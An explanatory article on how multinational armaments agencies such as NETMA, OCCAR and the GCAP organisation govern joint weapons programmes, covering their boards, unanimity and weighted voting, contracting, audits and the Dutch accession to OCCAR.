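# Multinational armaments agencies: how states govern joint weapons programmes and how they vote

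## What a multinational armaments agency does

A multinational armaments agency, or programme agency, is a permanent office that manages a joint weapons programme and signs its contracts on behalf of the participating states. These states pay for the work and send representatives to a board, which instructs the agency and approves its spending. For example, the NATO Eurofighter and Tornado Management Agency (NETMA), near Munich, manages the programme for the Eurofighter Typhoon, a combat aircraft that Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom developed together. NETMA's staff come from the participating states, and it places joint contracts with industry so that the four defence ministries do not each have to negotiate their own.

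In 1998–99 the United Kingdom spent 13 per cent of its defence equipment budget on 64 joint equipment programmes with 19 partner nations, according to *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. Only some of these programmes had an agency. Specially formed international offices ran a little over a third of them, and the partners managed the rest through one state's office or through separate national offices that kept in touch.

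### Why states develop weapons together

The first reason to develop weapons jointly is to share the cost. A combat aircraft needs a design, prototypes and flight tests whether the customers buy a hundred or six hundred, and partners can split that bill. However, joint development also raises the total. The National Audit Office compared officials' cost forecasts at the time of approval for five programmes, and in every case joint development was forecast to cost at least a third more in total than a comparable national project. Eurofighter, with four partners, was forecast at 196 per cent of the national alternative. Britain's share of development was 33 per cent, so it could expect to pay about 65 per cent of the cost of going alone. The national estimate cannot be checked, because the national aircraft was never built.

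Longer production runs should also save money. Consultants to the National Audit Office estimated that the unit cost of defence equipment can fall by up to 10 per cent each time output doubles. They also estimated that joint programmes achieve only about half the economies of scale of national ones, which the auditors blamed partly on governments wanting production lines at home.

The military case for joint programmes is that forces with the same equipment can draw on each other's spares and work together more easily. Britain, the Netherlands, France and Belgium support several naval gas turbines jointly, and pooling spares for one of them, the Spey, cut costs by 20 per cent a year. However, shared equipment can diverge as countries modify it. Only 30 per cent of later modifications to the Tornado, the combat aircraft that Germany, Italy and Britain built before Eurofighter, applied to all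 three air forces.

Governments also join for jobs, technology and diplomacy. Italy paid half the development cost of the EH101 helicopter, even though Britain planned to buy more of the aircraft, because Italy mainly wanted work for its industry. The National Audit Office noted that the partners' formal agreements mostly leave out such motives.

### What the partners have to decide

Participating states sign a memorandum of understanding that sets their shares, payments and rules for one phase of a programme, such as development or production. A state that signs for development has not promised to buy the finished weapon. Britain committed itself to producing the Medium Range TRIGAT anti-tank missile, then withdrew when its partners made no similar commitment.

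The partners first agree on the requirement, which sets out what the weapon must be able to do. On Eurofighter they needed a year to agree on performance and three more to settle which parts could use existing designs and which needed new development. The partners in two other projects, a NATO frigate and a short-range air-to-air missile, left no time for that second step, and their co-operation collapsed when basic differences emerged.

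The agency then manages the budget and the contracts, and later the changes to both. When one state changes its plans, the costs can change for every partner. In 1993 Germany cut its order for COBRA, a radar that locates enemy artillery, from 28 systems to 5. The contractor's maximum price no longer held, the unit cost rose by 25 per cent, and the partners lost 42 months while they negotiated savings and obtained new national approvals.

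Orders also affect work share, the part of the industrial work that goes to each state's companies. On the Tornado programme, the partners tied work share to the number of aircraft each planned to buy, so when Germany cut its planned purchase by 98 aircraft, Britain's share rose from 42.5 to 47.7 per cent. Matching a state's work to its payments within each programme is called *juste retour*. OCCAR, a European organisation that manages many joint programmes, has replaced it with a looser balance across programmes and years.

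Partners also need to agree on exports, because a state that sells the finished weapon abroad is also selling its partners' technology. Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom are developing a new combat aircraft for 2035 through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Under their treaty, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Convention on the Establishment of the “Global Combat Air Programme”*, each state supports the others' exports as far as its laws and national security interests allow. A government with doubts about a particular customer raises them in high-level consultations.

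Finally, the partners need terms for leaving. A state can quit the GCAP treaty on twelve months' notice. The period for OCCAR is six months under its founding treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (UK Government, 2007). Under both treaties, a departing state must meet its commitments until the day it leaves. Full withdrawal can cost more than staying, which is why Britain remained in the development of another missile, the Long Range TRIGAT, after deciding not to buy it.

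### From ministry to subcontractor

The agreement that created NETMA shows how these decisions reach a factory. Spain's parliament published it as *Memorándum de Entendimiento número cinco* (1995) in its official gazette, the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales.

The defence ministries are at the top. They conclude the memoranda and supply the money. The most important official in each is usually the national armaments director, the senior person responsible for buying defence equipment. These directors meet regularly at NATO and also do much of the work of governing joint programmes. According to Impactpool's *OCCAR*, a profile on a recruitment site, the defence ministers of OCCAR's member states have delegated their seats on its board to their armaments directors, or to other suitable representatives, for day-to-day business.

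NETMA has two levels of board below the ministries. The upper level is a joint steering committee, which approves draft memoranda, admits new partners, rules on proposed sales to other countries and chooses the agency's general manager. Two boards of directors, one for Tornado and one for Eurofighter, control the programmes under the committee's guidance. They approve the budgets, every new contract, and any amendment that affects cost, delivery dates, technical specifications or performance. They also approve the measures that keep work share in line with cost share.

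NETMA's staff draft the main contracts, negotiate them within limits that the boards set, check the invoices and pay them from the states' contributions. The general manager signs a contract only after the states in that programme have approved it. The states also pay the agency's administrative costs. Initially, Britain covered 36.9 per cent of these, Germany 35.55 per cent, Italy 21.05 per cent and Spain, which takes part only in Eurofighter, the remaining 6.5 per cent.

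The agency signs the contract with a prime contractor, the company or consortium that answers to it for the whole product. For the Typhoon, this is Eurofighter GmbH. Eurofighter announced a contract worth about €4 billion to keep the aircraft supplied with parts and repairs from August 2021 to the end of 2026. NETMA's deputy general manager signed it for the customers. The prime contractor hires, pays and instructs the subcontractors that make the components.

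The ministries are involved again at this lowest level. Under the NETMA memorandum, each state supervises the technical and financial aspects of the work that companies do on its territory. It provides quality inspectors and price auditors, and advises the agency on how the terms of the main contracts and subcontracts would affect that state domestically. A factory in Bavaria or Lancashire therefore deals with its own government as well as the company that hired it.

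All of this work depends on government funding. Kington (2026), in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*, reported on 1 July that the British government had found essential funding for GCAP on the day that cash for the aircraft was due to run out. A £4.6 billion development contract for the three countries' national champions followed two days later (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). The prime contractor is Edgewing, according to Aviation Week's *Edgewing Secures $6B Contract To Advance GCAP Development* (2026). When the governments signed the treaty, the industrial leaders were Leonardo, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and BAE Systems (BAE Systems, 2023, *National industry leaders welcome Italy, Japan and UK Government agreement*).

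### Three ways to organise the buying

States can co-operate without buying jointly. For the Storm Shadow cruise missile, France and Britain signed separate contracts with the same industrial group, which reconciled their requirements itself. States that want to buy jointly have mostly used one of three arrangements.

**One nation buys for all.** One state's procurement office holds the contract, and the other states buy through it. Britain did this for the United States on DIRCM, a system that protects aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The two countries split the development cost equally, and each paid for its own production under a separate schedule in the contract, which Britain managed. This arrangement avoids the need for a new institution, but a partner that doesn't hold the contract has to secure its influence in some other way, usually by paying for it. On TRACER, an armoured vehicle,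 Britain wanted 316 vehicles and the United States at least 1,000, yet Britain paid half the cost of the definition phase to keep an equal say. On the Joint Strike Fighter, Britain paid about a tenth of the cost of an early phase, which the National Audit Office thought enough for only limited influence.

**A programme agency under NATO.** The partners create a body for their own programme, and the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, grants it organisational, administrative and financial independence. Any NATO country may join by signing the memorandum of understanding, but no country has to. According to NATO's *Key to Organisations and Agencies and Other Subordinate Bodies*, a title ending in "Organisation" normally covers the whole structure, including the board, while "Agency" means only the executive office. For example, NAMMO was the organisation for Tornado, and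 NAMMA was its agency.

**OCCAR is a standing organisation that serves many programmes.** It has its own treaty and legal personality, so it can sign contracts in its own name. Its members assign programmes to it one at a time, and only the states that take part in a programme decide how to run it. States outside OCCAR can join individual programmes, as Australia, Sweden and Turkey have done. Using OCCAR saves partners from inventing procedures and hiring a new office for every weapon, but they have to accept general rules that they did not write for the particular programme.

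GCAP does not fit neatly into any of these because it has a treaty and legal personality outside NATO, like OCCAR, but exists for one programme, as the NATO agencies usually do.

### The main bodies

The table lists the bodies that matter most for the comparison. The dates for NAMMA, NEFMA and NETMA come from the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes Generales, and the date for NAPMA comes from NAPMO's *NAEW&C Programme Management Organisation*. For the HAWK organisation and NAHEMA, the table gives the year in which NATO (1997) included them in its logistics handbook, but both are older.

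| Body | Date | Product |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK organisation | Active by 1997 | HAWK surface-to-air missile |
| NAMMA | May 1969 | Tornado combat aircraft |
| NAPMA | December 1978 | NATO's airborne early-warning aircraft |
| NEFMA | February 1987 | Eurofighter combat aircraft |
| NAHEMA | Active by 1997 | NH90 military helicopter |
| NETMA | January 1996 | Tornado and Eurofighter, in place of NAMMA and NEFMA |
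| OCCAR | November 1996; treaty in force January 2001 | Many, including the A400M transport aircraft, the Boxer armoured vehicle and the COBRA radar |
| GCAP organisation | Treaty signed December 2023 | Combat aircraft for 2035 |

Several of these agencies are still operating. The heads of NETMA, NAHEMA and NAPMA met at NETMA's offices in May 2025, according to NCIA's *Heads of NATO Agencies strengthen collaboration in Germany* (2025). The newest agency gained its legal basis in late 2024, when the UK Government updated its entry for the *Convention on the Establishment of the "Global Combat Air Programme"* (2023) to record ratification.

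The founders of such an agency must decide who can block a decision. NETMA's general manager cannot sign until the participating states approve, so it matters greatly whether approval requires all of them or most of them. The founders must also decide who controls industry, because each ministry is a customer of the prime contractor but also wants work for companies in its own country. It is hard to establish whether these choices affected what the weapons cost or when they arrived, because no group of states has built the same aircraft under two different sets of rules.

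## The NATO programme agencies

NATO has a standard legal form for joint weapons programmes, the NATO production and logistics organisation. In each one, the participating states act through a board, and the staff form the agency.

NETMA is unusual because it serves two organisations, NAMMO for the Tornado and NEFMO for the Eurofighter. Spain belongs only to NEFMO.

### How a charter creates an organisation

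The participating states agree a charter, and the North Atlantic Council approves it. One full example is the charter of the NATO Airlift Management Organisation (NAMO), which 15 allies set up to buy and support C-17 transport aircraft. The Council approved the charter in June 2007, and it appears in the Government of Slovenia's *Uredba o ratifikaciji Ustanovne listine Organizacije zveze Nato za upravljanje zračnega prevoza* (2008). NATO has since merged NAMO into a larger body. NAMO's charter is a guide to the general model, but NETMA has its own charter, and its exact rules may differ.

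The Council created NAMO under Article 9 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which lets it set up subsidiary bodies. NAMO had no separate legal personality. It shared NATO's privileges and immunities and its legal personality, which comes from an agreement the allies signed in Ottawa in 1951. It could therefore buy aircraft and sign contracts in NATO's name without a treaty to make it a legal person, although Slovenia still ratified the charter by government decree.

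When a programme uses NATO's name, a company or an accident victim might try to hold the whole alliance responsible, including allies that don't take part. NAMO's members therefore jointly accepted all costs and liabilities, under a formula their board would decide. Other allies wanted a high-level written assurance of this, and before the Council adopted the charter, NATO ministers endorsed a "legal and political commitment" that non-participating allies would bear no responsibility for the programme or its aircraft.

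Another ally could join NAMO only if every existing member voted for it. States in the Partnership for Peace, NATO's co-operation scheme for non-members, could also take part with the Council's approval, but they did not share NATO's legal personality. Ministers agreed in advance to admit Sweden and Finland, which were outside NATO at the time. The charter set no notice period for leaving, whereas the GCAP and OCCAR treaties have fixed periods. A departing state had to agree terms with the remaining states.

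The Council kept some control over the new body. Only the Council could amend the charter or dissolve NAMO, and all the members had to request either step jointly. NATO's Secretary General sent a liaison officer who could speak at board meetings but not vote. If the Secretary General thought that a board decision broke the charter or endangered NATO's general interests, the matter could go to the Council. The board also needed the Council's approval in principle before making an agreement with a non-participating country outside NATO or with another international organisation.

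The board settled everything else about the programme, including its policy, budget and contracts. Where a contract with a company provided for arbitration, the charter set the procedure and allowed no appeal. The two sides had 30 days to agree on an arbitrator. If they failed, each named one, and those two chose a third arbitrator of a different nationality from their own.

### One office for two aircraft

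NAMMO, the Tornado organisation, and NEFMO, the Eurofighter organisation, kept their own boards and memoranda of understanding when they formed NETMA. Spain belongs only to NEFMO, so it has no vote on the Tornado even though it helps pay for the agency that manages it. The two boards approve NETMA's administrative budget together.

NETMA also keeps separate accounts for its own running costs, Tornado and Eurofighter. According to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025), which covers the running costs, NETMA had 253 posts and spent €54.2 million on its administration in 2024, 81 per cent of it on staff. NETMA put its running costs at about 0.9 per cent of all spending on its programmes, which implies a total of roughly €6 billion.

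Tornado accounted for €619 million of that total, according to NATO's separate report on NAMMO, *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2025). NETMA does not carry the programme's financial risk. It cannot borrow and has no capital, so it asks for contributions in advance. If a state fails to pay its share of the administrative budget, NETMA expects the others to cover the gap. If the shortfall is in the Tornado budget, the other states would only be consulted about covering it.

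Three of NETMA's divisions manage Eurofighter, one manages Tornado, and the contracts, finance and business divisions serve both. The Tornado division is preparing to close its programme because the last aircraft are due to leave service in 2030, but it also has to keep them useful until then. In 2024 it was still arranging for the Tornado to carry a new anti-radar missile, and the three states added €13.9 million to that year's budget, mostly for extra engineering work.

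### From a request to a signed contract

A ground-attack upgrade for the second production batch of Typhoons shows how the states, the agency and industry work together. Britain needed it most urgently. According to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), industry received the first request in April 2005 and took a year to produce an acceptable proposal.

National experts examine such a proposal before the board does. Both of NETMA's programmes have expert committees under their boards. On the NAMO model, such committees cannot make decisions, but the board must consider their recommendations. In the organisation for NATO's early-warning aircraft, the committees meet a few weeks before each board meeting, which gives governments time to act on the advice.

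NETMA's staff negotiate the contract within limits the board has set, and government investigators examine the price. NETMA has a dedicated computer system to manage these investigations for future Eurofighter modifications. The investigations can also recover money later. On Tornado in 2024, their conclusions led companies to issue more credit notes, which was one reason spending was €57 million below budget.

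The decision then depends on the national governments, which instruct their board members. Each ministry has to find money for the upgrade and get the project through its own approval process. In 2011, the British ministry had yet to approve £2.6 billion of its planned Typhoon spending. Sometimes the states have to agree on more than money. For the ground-attack upgrade, all four had to consent to the use of the test aircraft and equipment.

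Finally, the board votes. Each state has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so Spain can block a contract as easily as Britain, whatever their shares of the programme. The suggested limit for a decision is 40 working days, but the National Audit Office found that states could struggle to meet it. Once every state has approved, the general manager can sign the contract with the prime contractor. Industry expected to start delivering this upgrade in June 2012, seven years after the first request.

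A state that cannot wait may be able to pay for a change by itself, as Britain did for the ground-attack upgrade to its first batch of Typhoons.

For routine business, the North Atlantic Council reaches unanimity through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects by a deadline. In November 2025, the Secretary General gave the allies eight days to object to the publication of NETMA's accounts and audit. None did, and their silence counted as the Council's approval. A government that has no opinion or is late with its paperwork therefore does not hold up the others. NETMA's main contracts, however, need the states' explicit approval.

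### What the general manager can decide

The general manager runs the programme day to day, using powers from the board. The table shows how NAMO's charter divided the main decisions. A5 is a senior grade on NATO's civilian pay scale.

| Matter | General manager | Board |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Places routine contracts if the board has delegated the authority | Decides on the rest, or delegates them case by case |
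| International agreements | Cannot conclude them, even with the board's permission | Concludes them, in some cases with the Council's prior approval |
| Budget | Drafts it and works within it | Approves it |
| Appointments | Fills posts below A5 | Approves the staffing plan and appointments at A5 and above |
| Dismissals | Dismisses staff whose appointment did not need board approval | Must approve the dismissal of anyone whose appointment it approved |
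| Board meetings | Organises and attends them, without a vote | Gives each state one vote |

NETMA's general manager has little freedom over the main contracts. Because the boards hold powers of approval, the manager can only make minor amendments and administer contracts that the states have already approved.

Agency heads have more discretion in running their offices. Under NATO's financial regulations, once the budget has been approved, they can commit money for that year's goods and services if the financial controller agrees. At NETMA, these include software, cleaning and security guards. Departures from competitive bidding still need formal approval, which may have to come from a committee of national representatives.

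### Staff and the sharing of posts

NAMO's charter provided for three groups of staff. NATO civilians had international status and its privileges, and the board had to limit these staff to posts that needed those privileges. Military personnel seconded from national forces came under the allies' 1951 agreement on the status of their forces. Other employees had no international status and worked on terms that the board set in agreement with the host country. NETMA also employs civilian and military staff.

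The participating states want their own nationals in the office. Under NAMO's charter, the board approved a list of posts that set out the distribution of staff, and the general manager worked towards that distribution, provided that the candidates were qualified. NETMA has four directors, one from each state, although Spain's initial share of the administrative costs was far smaller than Britain's.

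In 2024, NETMA spent €1.6 million less on personnel than budgeted because some posts were vacant and others were filled late. Senior staff also leave before long programmes finish. A general manager of NAMO served for three years, with a possible extension of up to two. On the same terms, no one could have led NETMA from the first request for the ground-attack upgrade to its delivery.

Austria and Saudi Arabia, which bought Typhoons without joining the programme, have liaison officers at NETMA. They reimburse the agency for the resources these officers use.

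### What the auditors check

The International Board of Auditors for NATO (2012), an independent body with six members, reports to the North Atlantic Council and carries out financial and performance audits of NATO bodies. NAMO's charter gave the auditors access to any information they needed and let the organisation's board comment before the report went to the Council. NATO's central staff budget paid for the audit, so allies outside the programme shared this small cost.

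Auditors gave NETMA's 2024 accounts an unqualified opinion, which means that they found the accounts fair and found no sign of misused funds. The first version would have led to a qualified opinion because NETMA had counted about €1.5 million of travel costs as its own income and spending, when it was only handling the money for others. NETMA corrected the error during the audit.

The auditors also found that NETMA had paid €220,479 in advance for software licences that mostly covered 2025. It had used the 2024 budget without obtaining the authority to commit money for a future year. NETMA agreed to change its internal rules.

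In an older dispute that remained open, the auditors wanted NETMA to put its cleaning and security contracts out to competition. NETMA replied that it had only extended existing contracts, and that extensions did not require a new competition. The auditors disagreed, because the contracts had no end date and NETMA merely revised their prices each year.

The Tornado accounts for 2024 also received an unqualified opinion, with no new recommendations. The auditors commented only on the label on money that the states had contributed but NETMA had not yet spent. The opinions on the 2023 accounts of NAMMO, NETMA and NAPMA, the agency for the early-warning aircraft, were also unqualified, according to NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2024), although NAPMA had to resubmit its accounts.

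These are good results, but they only cover bookkeeping and compliance. An agency could pay too much for an upgrade, receive it years late and still have accurate accounts. The sums in dispute were also tiny compared with the programmes' budgets. National auditors' reports are more useful for judging whether the joint arrangements gave the states good value.

NATO's usual financial rules limit how long an agency can carry unspent money forward. In 2022, the Council let NAMMO and NEFMO depart from several of these rules, and NAMMO now takes its unspent funds into account in the next year's budget. This suits a programme in which engineering work often slips from one year to the next.

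### NAPMA and NAHEMA

NAPMA manages the modernisation and support of NATO's airborne early-warning aircraft, known as AWACS. Its parent organisation, NAPMO, has 16 member states, according to the Dutch government page *NATO Airborne Early Warning & Control (NAEW&C) Programma Management Agency (NAPMA)*, published by Netherlands and You.

The main difference from NETMA is who owns the aircraft. Tornados and their spare parts belong to the individual states, and NAMMO owns nothing. But NATO itself owns and operates the 14 early-warning aircraft, as NAPMA's *NATO's eye in the SKY* explains. A member of NAPMO therefore cannot upgrade only its own part of the fleet, the way Britain upgraded its own Typhoons. NAMO owned its C-17s, but its charter excluded flying them, so the participating states had to organise that separately.

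NAPMO also needs more support to prepare its decisions. According to NAPMA's *NAPMO Board of Directors*, the board has one member from each state and meets at least twice a year, whereas NAMO's charter required only one meeting a year. One committee advises the board on operations, plans and logistics, and another on policy and finance. More than 100 national representatives sit on the board and these two committees. A secretariat outside the agency supports them and answers to the board and its chairman, which gives the states help that is independent of the people they supervise. At NAMO, the general manager organised the board's meetings.

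NAHEMA, the agency for the NH90 military helicopter, is closer to NETMA because it manages a product that states buy for their own forces and works with a group of European companies. Unlike NETMA, it serves a single programme, so it does not have to divide its staff and costs between two boards with different members.

### The reform of 2010 to 2012

By 2010, NATO had 14 agencies in seven countries. Defence ministers began reforming them that June. NATO (2012) said the reform was meant to improve governance and efficiency and eventually save money. The allies' leaders endorsed it at the Lisbon summit in November. They wanted to group the agencies' work under three headings: support, communications and information, and procurement.

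On 1 July 2012, a new NATO support agency replaced the agencies for maintenance and supply and for central European fuel pipelines, along with NAMO's airlift agency. Several communications bodies merged into another new agency the same day. These mergers did not remove national vetoes. According to NATO, all members of the communications organisation still had to agree on fundamental issues such as policy and finance.

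Procurement reform went more slowly. Under the plan in NATO (2011), NETMA and NAHEMA were to become programme offices of a new procurement agency while staying close to their industrial partners. But in 2012 NATO created only a small procurement organisation, which had until 2014 to design its own structure. In the meantime NETMA, NAHEMA, NAPMA and two other programme agencies carried on. NATO left their future to the participating states, and the agencies could continue until they had completed their missions.

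NATO had practical reasons to leave the programme agencies alone. It had promised not to interrupt important capabilities during the reform, and the agencies were in the middle of large contracts. All allies belong to the organisation that runs the communications agency, but only four states pay for Eurofighter, and they would have had little reason to let the other allies supervise it. If NETMA's charter is like NAMO's, those four states would also have had to request any change to the charter jointly.

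The possible savings were also small. At 2024 prices, cutting NETMA's running costs by a fifth would save about €11 million a year, or less than 0.2 per cent of what the states spend through it. A merger that delayed even one large contract could easily cost more.

The support organisation later took on procurement and became the NATO Support and Procurement Organisation. New programmes have gone to its agency, NSPA. It already manages work on the replacement for the early-warning aircraft, a future helicopter and ground-based air defences, according to Defence Industry Europe's *New NSPA acquisition capabilities to be established*. States that start a programme there do not need a new charter or office, and in this respect NSPA is more like OCCAR than NETMA.

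## OCCAR and the powers its members gave it

France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom set up OCCAR in November 1996 to run many joint programmes through one permanent organisation. They signed its treaty, the Convention, at Farnborough on 9 September 1998, and it took effect on 28 January 2001. Belgium joined in 2003 and Spain in 2005.

### What the founders wanted to change

The four governments wanted joint programmes to cost less over a weapon's whole life, according to the preamble to the Convention, which the UK Government published in full. They thought this would require new methods of managing programmes, better procedures for awarding contracts, and prime contractors that were truly integrated across borders.

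A standing organisation also gave the member states a way to loosen the rules on work share. An agency that buys one aircraft can balance each state's work against its payments only within that aircraft's budget. When one organisation runs many programmes, a state whose companies get little work on a missile can get more on an armoured vehicle. The states replaced *juste retour* with this global balance.

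OCCAR's founders planned for it to do more than any of the NATO programme agencies. Under Article 8, it can manage one member's purely national programme, write common technical specifications and plan joint research. It can also co-ordinate national decisions about the defence industry and investment in test facilities. The founders called OCCAR a practical step towards a European Armaments Agency.

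OCCAR has not become that agency. It mainly carries out projects and makes no European policy, according to the Dutch government's 2026 written answers to parliament, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*. The European Union has a separate defence agency.

Article 6 requires each member to give preference to equipment that it helped to develop through OCCAR. It addresses a problem in earlier programmes, where states paid to develop a weapon and then did not buy it. The duty is weak, because a government that no longer wants that kind of weapon does not have to buy any.

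### The Board of Supervisors

The Board is OCCAR's highest authority. It meets twice a year, and any member can call an extra meeting. The representatives elect a chair from among themselves for a one-year term, renewable once. The director and deputy director may attend but not vote.

OCCAR's own staff act as the Board's secretariat, whereas the board for NATO's early-warning aircraft has a separate one.

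The Board approves the budgets and accounts, adopts the rules on procurement, staff and security, and appoints the senior managers. It can delegate much of its work to committees, but it must keep four powers for itself:

- recommending new members
- assigning a programme to OCCAR
- creating or dissolving committees
- appointing the auditors

Most decisions require unanimity, but the members use weighted voting for a short list of matters. The Dutch government says they always try to agree without a vote.

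Programme committees supervise the individual programmes, and only the participating states can take decisions in these committees. Unlike NETMA's two boards, they all work under one treaty and one set of rules.

OCCAR's Board has no equivalent of the North Atlantic Council above it. The members amend the Convention themselves, and all of them must accept any change. They can also expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, provided all the others agree.

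### The director and the staff

The Convention calls OCCAR's agency the Executive Administration. Its director serves for three years and can stay for up to three more. The central office in Bonn houses the directorate and the divisions for future tasks, contracts, finance and administration.

Separate programme divisions manage the weapons and work near the companies that make them. In 2026 they had offices in eight cities, including Saint-Nazaire, La Spezia, Seville and Munich, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2026), the explanatory memorandum to the Dutch accession bill.

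Article 20 gives these divisions the powers to handle daily management with "the greatest possible degree of autonomy". They must prioritise performance, risk and cost, and remain subject to the Board's regulations. The article also forbids "dual manning", so two states cannot each place an official in the same job. This should save salaries and make clear who is responsible for a task.

The founders also tried to separate the staff from their governments. Each staff member signs a declaration promising not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside authority. The director and deputy make theirs in front of the Board. In return, the member states promise to respect the international character of the staff's work. Staff may not hold a paid government job at the same time.

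OCCAR recruits staff from member and partner states based on suitability, although the Convention requires it to take account of which states participate in its programmes. The Dutch memorandum contrasts this with some NATO bodies, where states are expected to fill particular posts. Staff usually stay about six years, sometimes a few years longer.

The declaration does not appear to cover seconded personnel who have no contract with OCCAR, because the Convention's definition of "staff" leaves them out. OCCAR also expects members to provide people for the programmes they join. Officials who hope to return to a defence ministry have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the declaration covers them.

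### Who decides what

The table follows a programme from the first decision to delivery. It combines the Convention with the Dutch government's account of how projects work.

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a state takes part | That state's government |
| Whether OCCAR takes on the programme | The Board |
| What the weapon must do | The participating states, in consultation with OCCAR |
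| Which suppliers to propose, and on what terms | The agency, which runs the selection and negotiates |
| Whether to award the contract | The Board, or a committee with delegated authority |
| How to supervise the programme | The programme committee |
| How to manage it from day to day | The programme division |
| How to bring the weapon into service | Each state's armed forces |

The director's powers depend mostly on the Board. Article 21 leaves the director's detailed responsibilities to a document that the Board approves. Article 41 also gives the Board the power to sign contracts, which it can delegate to the director, or it can authorise individual signatures. The members could therefore make a director much stronger or weaker without changing the treaty.

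The Convention itself gives the director few specific powers and duties. The director can propose procurement rules, must report to the Board each year, and must lift a staff member's legal immunity when it would obstruct justice and lifting it would not harm OCCAR's interests. The director's main advantage over the head of a new single-programme agency is probably that OCCAR already has procurement rules.

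### Contracts, property and audits

Besides signing contracts, OCCAR can own property and bring cases in court under Article 39. OCCAR and a contractor can choose which country's law applies to their contract.

OCCAR is immune from most lawsuits in national courts, which could leave a contractor without a remedy if OCCAR failed to pay. The Convention therefore calls for an arbitration clause in every programme contract, and OCCAR cannot use its immunity to avoid an arbitrator's award.

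Unsuccessful bidders can ask OCCAR for its reasons, and they can file a complaint with OCCAR and then take it to a Procurement Appeal Board. Dutch procurement law, which implements the EU's defence procurement directive, does not apply to OCCAR's contracts. According to the Dutch memorandum, OCCAR's own rules give it more room to award a contract directly to one company.

OCCAR owns the property it buys with its administrative budget. The states that paid for prototypes, tools and test equipment own them and share their use.

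National auditors can examine any document about the central office or a programme their state takes part in. They normally have to consult each other and the director first, partly to protect other states' information. OCCAR also has a Board of Auditors, with one representative from each member, which audits the accounts and checks whether OCCAR uses its resources efficiently. It works independently but, unlike NATO's auditors, reports to the same board that directs the agency.

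### Programmes and money

OCCAR has no investment budget. Its members pay for the central office, but the states that choose to join a programme fund it. OCCAR cannot start a weapon programme on its own or continue one after those states stop paying.

The participating states also carry the financial risk. If development goes badly or production costs rise, they normally pay the difference, under terms they set in a programme decision.

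According to the Dutch memorandum, OCCAR was managing 24 projects in 2026. The largest include the A400M transport aircraft, the Boxer armoured vehicle and naval ships for France and Italy. Others cover radios, radars, torpedoes, missiles and software. A project can leave OCCAR. OCCAR bought a fleet of tanker aircraft for a group of states that includes the Netherlands, then handed the project to NSPA, the NATO support agency, which manages the aircraft.

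Seven of the 24 projects receive EU money. For these, the European Commission sets the budget and chooses the consortium of companies and research institutes, and OCCAR then manages the work. This is a large change from the Convention, under which OCCAR and the participating states choose the supplier.

The EU can also be the main funder. In HYDIS, a study of defences against hypersonic missiles, the European Defence Fund provides €80 million, while Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands pay about €60 million between them. The fund provides €65 million of the €101 million for E-NACSOS, which will let warships share sensor data about air threats.

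Some Dutch members of parliament worried that OCCAR would become an instrument of EU defence policy. The Dutch government replied that OCCAR's members, including Britain, decide which projects it accepts. The government thought more EU-funded work was possible but did not expect formal ties with the Commission to grow. The members can refuse a project, but once they accept an EU-funded one, they must work with a consortium that the Commission selected.

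### Partners outside OCCAR, and members that leave

The Netherlands has long been an OCCAR partner, meaning a non-member that takes part in individual programmes. It began buying the Boxer with Germany in 2006.

Partners can have considerable influence within a programme, because Article 38 allows an arrangement in which the Board needs a partner's agreement for decisions that concern only that programme. But a partner has no vote on OCCAR's general rules, its director or which new programmes it accepts. The Dutch government also said that partners receive less information about future projects. Partners contribute to OCCAR's overheads for each project they join.

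OCCAR recently made partnership harder for non-members, which in practice now have to conclude a legally binding international agreement for each new project. Under Dutch law each agreement would be a treaty, which takes a relatively long time to conclude. Even with these agreements, the Netherlands would have no say in OCCAR's decisions.

The new rule makes membership more attractive to states that expect to join several projects. A state that wants only one weapon may still prefer to remain a partner, because a new member must join two treaties. The second treaty, the OCCAR Security Agreement of 2004, protects classified information.

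A member that wants to leave OCCAR must discuss the consequences with the other members before giving six months' notice. It must also leave the Security Agreement. After leaving, it is still bound by its obligations on security, damages and unresolved disputes, and by its other outstanding commitments.

### The Dutch accession

The Dutch government told parliament in 1997 that it planned to join OCCAR, and it introduced an accession bill in 2001. A year later, it asked parliament to suspend work on the bill because several parties doubted that the global balance would be good for Dutch industry. Defence budgets were shrinking, and the government was mostly trying to preserve existing companies.

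The government resumed the process in 2023, and OCCAR's members sent a formal invitation in February 2025. The defence minister announced a new bill on 22 May 2026 (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de minister van Defensie*, 2026).

In its answers to parliament that July, the government argued that rising defence budgets had removed the old worry about industry. It expected membership to help Dutch suppliers, which often struggle to enter the supply chains of large foreign manufacturers. Members' companies can compete for work even on programmes that their state has not joined. The government also expected to learn about new projects earlier and to have more influence over them. It named armoured vehicles, missiles and naval weapons as areas where OCCAR might be useful.

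The Netherlands expects to pay about €1.5 million a year towards OCCAR's general costs, on top of its payments for individual programmes. That amount could rise if OCCAR takes on more projects and needs a larger office.

The Dutch government could not say how much OCCAR work had gone to companies in each member state, because OCCAR reports those figures to its members in confidence and the Netherlands had not yet joined. The government therefore asked parliament to approve accession before it had seen the best evidence on the question that had stopped the first attempt to join.

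The Dutch upper house scheduled the bill for approval without debate on 6 October (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Both chambers have since approved it, according to Großwald's *Netherlands Joins OCCAR as Seventh Member State on 1 January 2027* (2026).

Parliament has approved Dutch membership, but the Netherlands will become a member only 30 days after the government deposits an instrument of accession with France, which keeps the treaty. To join on 1 January 2027, it would have to deposit the document by 2 December 2026.

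## Unanimity and weighted voting

When the Netherlands joins OCCAR, it will have five votes on the Board of Supervisors. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom have ten each, Spain has eight, and Belgium has five. The members use these weights only for a short list of decisions. Each state has a veto on everything else the whole Board decides, as it would on the board of a NATO programme agency.

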